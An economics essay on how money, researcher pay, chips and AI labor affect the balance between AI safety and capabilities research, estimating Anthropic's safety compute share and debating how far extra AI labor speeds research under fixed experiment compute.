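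This result rests on some strong assumptions. It treats capabilities and safety researchers as separate pools, each with its own wage, and all researchers as equally good. It also assumes that neither group buys enough chips to affect their price. The assumption of equal quality could be wrong in either direction. A rich group that gets first pick of candidates has a larger lead than its headcount alone would give it, but a group that has already hired the best people may have to pay more for worse ones.

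### One pool instead of two

The assumption of separate pools is more doubtful, because many of the same people could work on either capabilities or safety. If they all cared only about money, both sides would have to pay the same wage, and a side with 100 times the salary budget would hire 100 times as many researchers. Scarcity would raise the wage but would not change that ratio. It would limit the richer side's advantage only if exceptional researchers also cared about which side they worked on.

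The same kind of algebra shows how much they must care. Let m be the number of people who would choose capabilities for each person who would choose safety if the pay were equal. Let g be how strongly people respond to a pay gap, meaning the percentage by which the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers rises when relative pay rises by one percent. Then

capabilities researchers / safety researchers = m^(1/(1+g)) × (ratio of budgets)^(g/(1+g))

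If m is 1 and g is 0.5, a budget ratio of 100 to 1 gives 4.6 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, just as it would with separate pools. If g is 5, it gives about 46. If three people would choose safety at equal pay for each one who would choose capabilities, m is one third. The ratio then falls from 4.6 to about 2.2 when g is 0.5, but only from 46 to about 39 when g is 5. A sense of mission therefore helps the safety side much less when many people would switch for money.

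### What the pay race shows

There is plenty of evidence that AI researchers will change employers for money. In July 2025, the press reported that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million to staff its new superintelligence lab. According to 宁明亮Seerning, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that Meta was making large offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus that large and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, reports that Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI in two weeks and that press accounts put the largest packages at up to $300 million over four years.

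The most extreme figures are disputed, but ordinary pay has gone up too. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in stock in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare* summarizes. That is 34 times the average at comparable technology companies in the year before they went public. In China, a researcher at a large technology company told 智能涌现 that an ordinary algorithm researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (roughly $280,000), up from 1 million the year before. Such a fast increase suggests that demand for researchers is growing much faster than supply.

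Money has also drawn people out of universities. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors from American universities over the past few years, according to a count by The Atlantic that 钟 cites. The professors include mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and economists as well as computer scientists. These hires add to the companies' staff now, but they may reduce the later supply of researchers because professors train the next generation.

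High pay has not obviously let one company accumulate talent. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count by People in AI in which Meta, despite very large offers, hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Meta might have lost many more without the high pay, and the count doesn't measure whether the people who arrived were better than those who left. In the same data, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%. One company can grow quickly by hiring from others, even when the total number of researchers hardly changes.

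A company may gain from hiring people who do little for it, because its rivals can no longer employ them. Seerning argues that employers set the top salaries based on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person instead. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors model a related strategy, which they call defensive hiring. An established company hires more researchers than it needs in order to raise wages, so that new companies that might have displaced it can't afford to enter. The strategy works best when the supply of researchers is inelastic. Hiring by capabilities developers can have the same effect on safety research, even if they intend no harm to it.

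People who move between companies also take knowledge with them, which makes talent a little less scarce than headcounts suggest. Researchers told 智能涌现 about a model's "recipe", meaning its size, its mix of data and the many small tricks a team learned from failed attempts. A researcher who changes jobs brings much of the recipe along, and after a few moves several companies have it. A company can therefore get part of what a whole team learned by hiring one person, though this knowledge is mostly about capabilities.

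### How far mission goes

Some researchers do accept less money to work on safety. AI companies have offered up to five times university salaries, according to a post on the blog The Counterfactual, so a safety researcher at a university may be giving up a lot. The post proposes using large philanthropic funds to hire senior researchers away from capabilities work. It says safety groups probably can't match the $250 million packages, but that senior researchers typically earn $500,000 to $1 million. It argues that offers at that level, together with the importance of the work, could move enough people to make a real difference.

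The proposal relies on a low m in the formula, meaning that at equal pay a good number of people would rather do safety work. The pay race doesn't test this, because most of the famous moves were between companies that do similar work. The clearest sign that mission matters comes from a February 2026 report by the data firm SignalFire, cited by 钟, which found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI. Anthropic presents itself as the more safety-minded company, but it was also growing quickly, which makes its stock attractive. It also trains frontier models, so someone who joins it out of concern about AI risk may end up doing capabilities research.

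The effect of mission may also fade as a company gets richer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more new hires were coming for the money instead of the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). People who join for money are easier to hire away with a higher offer.

### Chips are scarce too

It is only roughly true that compute is available at a fixed price. Chip factories and data centers take years to build, so in the short run a buyer may find nothing to rent. In February 2025 OpenAI delayed GPT-4.5 for some customers because, Altman wrote, the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Developers protect themselves with long contracts, such as OpenAI's November 2025 agreement to spend $38 billion on computing from Amazon over seven years.

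In the longer run, more money does increase the supply of compute. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and chips in 2026, over 70% more than the year before, according to 宁明亮Seerning. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices instead of more chips. The spending is also close to the limit of what the companies can fund from their own income, and Amazon's is about to exceed the cash its business brings in.

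The power formula also applies to compute if a buyer is large enough to push up the price of chips. With a supply elasticity of 2, a hundredfold larger budget would buy only about 21.5 times as much. But chip sellers, unlike researchers, don't much care who uses what they sell. A shortage raises the price for safety groups too, so a developer with 100 times the budget still gets about 100 times the compute. Large buyers may do even better through discounts and contracts signed years in advance, while a safety group with a new grant has to take what is left. A chip shortage therefore slows both sides but does little to narrow the gap between them.

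### Enhanced researchers as a fixed supply

The supply of biologically enhanced researchers would be even more inelastic than that of today's best people. With genetic selection before birth, the method that tsvibt defends, a child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in 2053. The supply in 2053 would be fixed by the number of births funded 25 years earlier, so a larger budget then could only raise the pay of the researchers who already existed.

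The cohort would probably be small as well. If parents used selection for 10,000 births a year and one child in fifty became an AI researcher, that would supply 200 researchers a year, starting in the 2050s. Ordinary education could add researchers sooner. Van Reenen finds that reaching talented but disadvantaged children early is probably the best long-run investment in innovation. A ten-year-old in 2027 would turn 25 in 2042, eleven years before the first enhanced adults.

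Once they grew up, enhanced researchers could work for whoever paid the most. If capabilities employers had 100 times the salary budget of safety groups and the researchers cared only about pay, about 2 of each year's 200 would go into safety. With g at 0.5 and no preference for either side, about 35 would. With the same g and three researchers preferring safety for each one who preferred capabilities, about 62 would. So the plan depends on the researchers' values, which selecting for intelligence can't guarantee.

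Proponents can answer that alignment research may gain mainly from a few extremely intelligent people, as tsvibt suggests. In that case, 35 a year could be plenty, and a fixed supply would at least stop capabilities developers from hiring thousands. But the most exceptional people are also the easiest for a rich employer to identify and make an offer to. In 2025, Meta sought particular researchers rather than hiring in bulk, and it could afford to approach each of them.

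## How much compute and money each side has

A rich employer's main advantage is compute, and how much each side has depends on which groups are counted. Inside a frontier developer, safety and capabilities teams share a pool of chips, and managers decide how to divide it. Independent safety groups, such as nonprofits and university labs, have to buy or borrow compute. Anthropic is the only developer with useful public figures, which are rough, and the figures for independent groups are rougher.

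### Anthropic's safety share of compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes figures on how the company divided its compute during a single week, July 13 to 20. About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

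Safety work used about 12% of the compute for research driven by AI agents. Business Today, Infobae and the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, all describe the figure this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) mistakenly gives 12% as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, is also wrong to write that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Both percentages are shares of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, and the safety work was mostly research rather than monitoring.

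The correct reading also implies a limit on the share of research compute the agents could have used. If a is the fraction of research compute that went to AI-driven research, then AI-driven safety work used 12% × a of all research compute. That can't exceed the 6% that all safety work used, so a was at most about one half.

Safety research also seems to rely on agents more heavily than capabilities research does. If AI-driven work used a fraction a of all research compute, it used 2a of the safety compute (12% × a divided by 6%) and about 0.94a of the rest. If a was 0.3, for example, those shares were 60% and 28%. Capabilities had about 7 times as much compute as safety in AI-driven research, compared with 16 times in research overall. One likely reason is that training a large model uses a lot of compute but needs few decisions from an agent during the run.

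The argument depends on compute per researcher. If a dollar of AI-driven compute supplies the same amount of labor in both fields, safety has 12% of Anthropic's AI labor, and capabilities researchers have more AI labor each only if safety researchers make up more than 12% of the research staff. Outsiders don't know whether they do. According to the blogger thezvi's review of the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its public share offering, the company has about 5,300 employees, but that includes salespeople and lawyers. If half of the staff did research, 12% would be about 320 safety researchers, and Anthropic could plausibly have more or fewer than that.

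Anthropic says compute is an imperfect measure of its investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise and safety research usually needs less compute than training a huge model. The second point is fair, since safety researchers also benefit from that training when they study the finished model or use it as an assistant. If 40% of research compute went to large training runs, safety's 6% share of the total would be 10% of the remainder.

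But safety researchers may also use little compute because they have little. A team that expects a small allocation will choose projects that fit it, such as experiments on small models, so its needs will look modest. A low share of compute going to safety is therefore weak evidence about how much compute safety researchers could use well.

### The same share in dollars

Anthropic's filing makes it possible to turn the percentage into money. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If 6% of this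 went to safety, then

safety compute ≈ 0.06 × $5.93 billion ≈ $356 million

for half a year, or about $700 million for a full year. The current rate is probably higher, because spending is rising quickly. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. With the same shares, safety compute at that pace would come to almost $900 million a year.

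These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. The 6% comes from one week in July, after the half-year had ended, and the share can change a lot from week to week. If a training run that used 30% of research compute finished and its chips sat idle, safety's share of the compute in use would rise from 6% to 8.6% without any new safety work.

The $5.93 billion is also what remains after subtracting the cost of serving users, so it includes uses such as employees having Claude write marketing copy. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which may differ in price for the same amount of computing. If safety teams mostly used the cheaper chips, their share of the money would be smaller than their share of the compute.

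The accounts also suggest how much revenue a developer gives up by using compute for safety. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so chips used for research could be earning money instead. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, using all $356 million of its safety compute to serve customers would have brought in about $2.4 billion more. This is an upper limit, since the additional customers would probably bring in less per dollar of compute than existing ones.

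Capabilities research costs Anthropic revenue in the same way, and about 16 times as much, but it also leads to better models that the company can sell. Some safety research does too, because customers want models that behave predictably, but a study of how a model might deceive its developers earns little or nothing.

### Projects that serve both aims

Some projects, such as training a model to follow instructions more closely, make it both safer and more useful, so the share of research compute a developer reports spending on safety can depend heavily on how it classifies them. Suppose 80% of a developer's research compute goes to projects that only improve capabilities, 6% to those that only improve safety and 14% to those that do both. The safety share is 6% if the developer counts the mixed projects as capabilities, 13% if it splits them evenly and 20% if it counts them as safety. Anthropic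 calls its own estimates conservative, which suggests that a looser definition of safety would have given higher ones.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by having companies move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. They count any compute that advances capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the work also helps safety. They admit that this definition has many unclear cases, but they don't think its exact wording matters as long as nobody can make large advances in capabilities under another label. The strict definition suits a slowdown, because a loose one would let a company continue capabilities research and call it safety. But using it to measure safety effort would give too low a figure, because it excludes projects that serve both aims.

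Their example of a company's disclosure uses invented numbers, but it shows which categories they would separate. Capabilities research takes 64% of all compute and other research takes 4%. Serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% both serves customers and produces training data. Programs that check for misuse take 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle. Separating misuse checks from research is useful because a developer needs more checks as it gains customers. If a company counted them as safety research, it could report a growing safety budget while its safety researchers got no more compute.

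Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is more plausible for total compute than for the share used for safety. An auditor can count chips and check the count against electricity use and bills, but has to understand a project to judge whether it is safety research.

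Dean and Larsen propose that companies log who ran each job, on which chips and with what code and data. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had labeled as something other than capabilities, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the result.

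They argue that careful auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's safety share, which is about 4% of all its compute (6% of the two thirds that goes to research). Such an audit could confirm that a company had cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, the kind of change Dean and Larsen have in mind, but it could not reliably detect a doubling of safety research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these. The evaluators could look at individual projects, but they would need an agreed rule for classifying the mixed ones.

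### What OpenAI and Google do not disclose

Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for OpenAI or Google because they would need to know each company's total spending on compute, how much of it goes to research, how much of that research spending goes to safety, and how the company labels mixed projects. OpenAI also filed for a share offering, but Tom's Hardware reports that it filed confidentially and that Altman then said the offering would not happen in 2026. OpenAI's best-known number is a 2023 promise to give 20% of the compute it had secured to work on controlling superintelligence. Google is even harder to study because it also uses its chips for search and other products and rents them to customers, including Anthropic.

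Anthropic's 6% safety share may not be typical. Its competitors' shares could well be lower if Anthropic really is more safety-minded than they are, or higher if they used broader definitions of safety. Anthropic's research spending also includes expensive training runs, which would lower the safety share at any frontier developer.

Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to companies that might rent it out, although a chip shortage can make it hard to get. So in most years, an independent safety group's main obstacle to getting compute is probably money.

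### What independent groups have

The best available figure for independent funding comes from a post in The Counterfactual about hiring away capabilities researchers. According to the post, the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave out $140 million "last year", apparently 2025. This is one writer's account of one funder. Governments also pay for safety research, for example through the UK's Alignment Project, and some companies donate compute. The $140 million also has to cover salaries, offices and other research costs, so much less than that goes to compute. There seems to be no published total for independent groups' compute budgets.

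Even so, Anthropic's safety teams may well use compute worth more than the independent field's entire budget, including salaries. That compute, at about $700 million a year, would be five times the size of Coefficient Giving's technical grants, and the other independent funders would have to spend about $570 million a year between them to make up the difference. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the estimate that 6% of Anthropic's research compute goes to safety. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $11.9 billion a year on research compute, and 1.2% of that is about $140 million, as much as Coefficient Giving's technical grants.

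Comparing a 2025 grant total with 2026 spending exaggerates the gap somewhat. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025. In the first half of that year, at least 51% of compute spending went to research and other internal uses. If that held for the whole year and safety got 6% of that share, safety compute cost about $225 million, which is still more than the grants. But nobody has published the safety share for 2025.

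The number of people in the field is just as uncertain. The Counterfactual says that "a few thousand people" work on AI risk, which could include people in policy and communication, and probably some at the developers. If 1,000 of them were independent technical researchers and a quarter of the $140 million bought compute, each researcher would have about $35,000 of compute a year. At $22.50 per agent-hour, that pays for roughly 1,560 hours of an agent's time, less than one full-time year.

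If Anthropic has 320 safety researchers, it has about $2.2 million of safety compute for each of them. That would buy about 99,000 hours of agent work at the same price, or 49 full-time years. The 320 is only a guess, but even if all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees did safety research, each would have about $134,000 of compute, almost four times as much as the independent researcher. AI assistance is therefore likely to speed up safety research more inside a rich developer than outside it.

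The table collects the figures. None of them measures compute per researcher.

| Figure | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | July 13–20, 2026 | Anthropic, in Business Today | Safety share of compute for AI research and development |
| 12% | July 13–20, 2026 | Anthropic, in Business Today | Safety share of compute for AI-driven research |
| $8.95 billion | First half of 2026 | Anthropic's filing, in Tom's Hardware | Compute and infrastructure for all purposes |
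| $2.38 billion | First half of 2026 | Anthropic's filing, in Tom's Hardware | Serving customers |
| At least $5.93 billion | First half of 2026 | Estimate by Tom's Hardware | Training, research and internal use |
| About $0.36 billion | First half of 2026 | 6% of $5.93 billion | Anthropic's safety compute, as an order of magnitude |
| $140 million | Apparently 2025 | The Counterfactual | One funder's technical safety grants, for all costs |
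| A few thousand | 2026 | The Counterfactual | People who work on AI risk, including policy |
| No public figure | | | Research and safety compute at OpenAI and Google |
| No public figure | | | Independent groups' total spending on compute |

The gap between developers and independent groups is probably growing. The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, as writing that his team roughly tripled its grants in a year by tripling its staff. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything. If two thirds of that went to research and 6% of the research compute went to safety, Anthropic would spend about $4 billion a year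 on safety compute.

Independent funding could also grow quickly. According to The Counterfactual, the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in OpenAI equity, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If the foundation spent 1% of its holdings on technical safety research each year, it would spend $1.8 billion annually, about 13 times what Coefficient Giving's team gave out. According to the post, research groups probably couldn't use billions soon, because the whole field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers and too few people to fund. Compute is easier to scale up than staff, but someone still has to decide which groups should get it. The money would also come from stakes in the developers, so the foundation would have the most to spend on safety when OpenAI was doing best as a business.

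## How far extra labor speeds each kind of research

A safety group with a new grant can quickly buy agents' time, but the agents' ideas are of little use until someone tests them, which takes compute. If labor can't make up for a shortage of experiments, a field with ten times the AI labor may hardly speed up. Capabilities and safety research may also depend on experiments to different degrees, in which case the same extra labor would speed up one more than the other.

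### Labor and experiment compute

Suppose ten people have enough chips for 20 experiments a week, and 90 agents join the team. The agents can write code faster, catch mistakes before a run starts, and try ideas on small models so that only the promising ones get large runs. This lets the team get more out of the same chips. But once the team has a good use for every hour of chip time, additional agents mostly wait for results.

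The elasticity of substitution, σ, which earlier described two kinds of research task, can also describe labor and experiment compute. If wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher.

When σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, like taxis and drivers. A new driver without a taxi carries no passengers, and a new researcher without experiment compute makes no progress. When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and a team with no chips at all could replace every experiment by thinking harder. Real research lies somewhere in between. A standard formula for the cases in between is

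F = [b × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−b) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is research labor (people and AI together) and b is a weight between zero and one that says how much compute matters. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes F = E^b × L^(1−b).

The table shows how research effort changes as labor grows and experiment compute stays fixed. Here b is 0.45 and both inputs start at one.

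| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 |
| Infinite | 6.0 | 55 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labor can raise research effort above about 2.2 times its starting level. There is a ceiling of this kind whenever σ is below one, and none when it is one or more. With ten times the labor, research effort is about 2.5 times as high at a σ of 2.58 as at 0.5, and with a hundred times the labor it is almost 19 times as high. The value of σ therefore matters more as AI labor gets cheaper.

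### A company with much less time

Nobody has run a frontier developer with a hundred times its usual labor, so in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen to one with much less. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, measured in H100-years. An H100-year is the work that one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, does in a year.

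| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier developer | Typical of a developer that hired fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

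AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp, which has the same compute as NormalCorp but far less labor, to achieve much less. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp by a similar amount in the other direction, so they expect it to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks fixed compute would limit AutomatedCorp to a small gain should explain why losing labor would slow research so much more than adding labor would speed it up.

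Extra labor could add little to research at a company that has already balanced its spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A hundredth of the usual water ruins the harvest, but a hundred times as much adds very little. They doubt that this effect matters much, because the compute available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the modern boom in AI, and research kept advancing at very different ratios of compute to labor.

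A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that the real bottleneck is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models grew along with the compute, so companies can't necessarily run many more such experiments than before. The commenter doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, could have led to tool use or reasoning models. In reply, Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. Using 1,000 times less training compute would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a company moving 20 times as fast would soon make up. The commenter agrees that this is plausible.

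Some of SlowCorp's disadvantage may also come from the sudden change in its resources rather than from a lack of labor, which would weaken the comparison. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher and only a week to use them, while an ordinary large training run takes longer. Today's research methods suit today's ratio of labor to compute. A company that had always had SlowCorp's resources would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much.

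### What four AI companies bought

Another way to estimate σ is to look at what companies buy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Suppose a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wants. Then the last dollar it spends on each must add the same amount of research. Let H be its staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. In the formula above, this condition gives

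E / H = [(b / (1−b)) × (w / r)]^σ

or, in logarithms,

ln(E / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + a constant.

σ is high if a company buys much more compute per person when chips become cheap relative to staff, and low if it hardly changes its mix. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from the slope of a line fitted to the companies' choices. They assume that all research labor before 2025 was human.

The data were hard to collect. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business-data company, and mix researchers with other staff. For wages, Whitfill and Wu used the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and otherwise job advertisements and salary websites. They took the price of compute from the rental rates of the chips that each company probably used. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they estimated it as a third of each company's training compute in every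 year. They based that ratio on a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024.

In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labor and research compute would be good substitutes, so a developer with much more AI labor could keep speeding up research without more chips.

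Their other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Let T be the compute used to train those models. The number of experiments is then

x × E / T

where x says how much smaller an experiment can be and still be informative. If E is a third of T and an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000 and the company can run about 333 experiments. In this version, σ comes out at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So labor and frontier experiments look like perfect complements, and more researchers without more experiments would achieve nothing.

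The same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages stay constant while the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured by total compute, σ is 2, because 100 is 10 squared. But suppose the company's largest models also need 100 times as much compute to train. Each frontier experiment then costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is zero when measured by frontier experiments.

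Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption about research compute causes a problem here. If research compute is always a third of training compute, E / T is always one third and the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show how companies respond when they can run more. The equation for this version also controls for training compute, which leaves only headcount to vary in E / H. The estimate therefore mostly measures whether staff numbers moved with relative prices, and the near-zero result is much weaker evidence than its small standard error suggests.

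The baseline estimate has problems too. Developers bought more compute over the decade partly because larger models kept working better, and would probably have done so even if chips had not become cheaper. The regression can mistake this enthusiasm for a response to price. It also uses only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The date ranges that Whitfill and Wu give for the four companies add up to 25.)

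They repeated both estimates with changes such as leaving out 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research, and found the same split each time. They don't choose between the versions. The baseline has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were right. That counts against the baseline but doesn't show that the other version is right, since both could be wrong.

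Other research gives some support to the idea that large experiments can reveal things small ones miss. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency may come from a handful of changes that matter more at larger scale, which researchers could easily miss if they tested only small models. Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better training data, and it isn't clear whether better data takes mainly labor or mainly compute.

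Historical data may not be able to settle how far extra labor speeds research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Because the two grew together, the data can't show what would have happened to one if the other had stopped growing. The paper's model assumes that algorithmic progress comes from compute investment, which rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone.

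### Why the elasticity matters for a runaway

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know σ because of a possible feedback loop. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can look for better algorithms still. If σ is above one, the loop can sustain itself, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below one, the shortage of experiments eventually stops the loop, unless each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this exception is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

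Forethought, a research organization, also considers the fixed supply of compute for experiments one of two main obstacles to a runaway. The other is the months it takes to train each new generation of models. It expects both to slow progress, but it finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it has been growing, so the loop could still accelerate.

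Better algorithms may also weaken the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality and twice as many AI researchers. This works if the company keeps experimenting on models of the same ability. If it instead uses the savings to improve its largest model, each frontier experiment takes as many chips as before, and the number it can run stays the same.

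### Exponents for labor and compute

A simple compromise sets σ at one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, the main writer of the post about slow corporations:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents add up to one, so multiplying both labor and compute by ten multiplies the pace by ten. Ten times the labor with the same compute multiplies the pace by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, and ten times the compute with the same labor multiplies it by about 2.8. Tadepalli presents the formula as one way to model research and says that his main result doesn't depend on it.

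The formula gives a speed-up of about 16 for AutomatedCorp, close to Greenblatt and Lifland's guess of 20. The company has 50 times as much working time and 50 times as many researchers, but Greenblatt and Lifland count the extra researchers as only about 3.2 times the labor because of duplicated effort. Together these make about 160 times the labor, and 160^0.55 is about 16. Their guess also includes an improvement in the quality of the researchers. The agreement isn't independent evidence, since Greenblatt contributed to both numbers. With σ at 0.5 and the same weights, the speed-up could not exceed about 2.2, however much labor was added.

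The formula also helps interpret claims about productivity. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading of this claim, in which Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in each hour. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the multiplier was about 1.55. By the formula, with fixed compute, four times the labor would have roughly doubled the rate of software progress, while 1.55 times the labor would have raised it by about 27%.

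In a July note from METR (2026), the writer guesses that Anthropic's overall research will go twice as fast when its researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. The speedup is smaller than the productivity gain because research needs compute as well as labor. The formula gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly two. The writer also warns that eight times as much code per researcher doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much research. Some of the code may add nothing, for instance if people had an AI write it because they enjoy doing so.

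### How much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from labor

The best evidence on what AI labor has done at a real company is METR's later assessment, published on November 5, 2026, which found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the figure behind that finding. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

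METR's estimate depends partly on results it saw for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that Anthropic's document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's number is higher because of the newer models. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

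METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, responding to the report, describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Tadepalli argues that METR gives AI too much credit. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers k times as productive. They now have k times as many ideas ready to test, so each chip that runs experiments becomes more valuable, and the company has a strong reason to add more of them. With the exponents above, and a constant price for compute, the sensible response is to increase experiment compute k times as well. The pace then rises by

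k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k

and labor accounts for only 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. If AI and the additional compute together explain the 80% that METR assigns to AI, AI's own part is 55% of 80%, or 44%. The other 36% belongs to compute. This is why Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

The two accounts imply very different amounts of AI labor. If Anthropic's pace doubled with no increase in experiment compute, its labor must have grown about 3.5 times. If compute grew by the same factor as labor, labor only had to double. Doubling AI labor alone would have raised the pace about 1.46 times, and doubling compute would have multiplied this by another 1.37. The difference matters for a safety team because it might receive more agents without a matching increase in chips for experiments.

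METR's findings don't settle the dispute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a developer can increase its experiment compute faster than its training compute. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. This finding is compatible with Tadepalli's account, because a company can escape a shortage by buying more chips.

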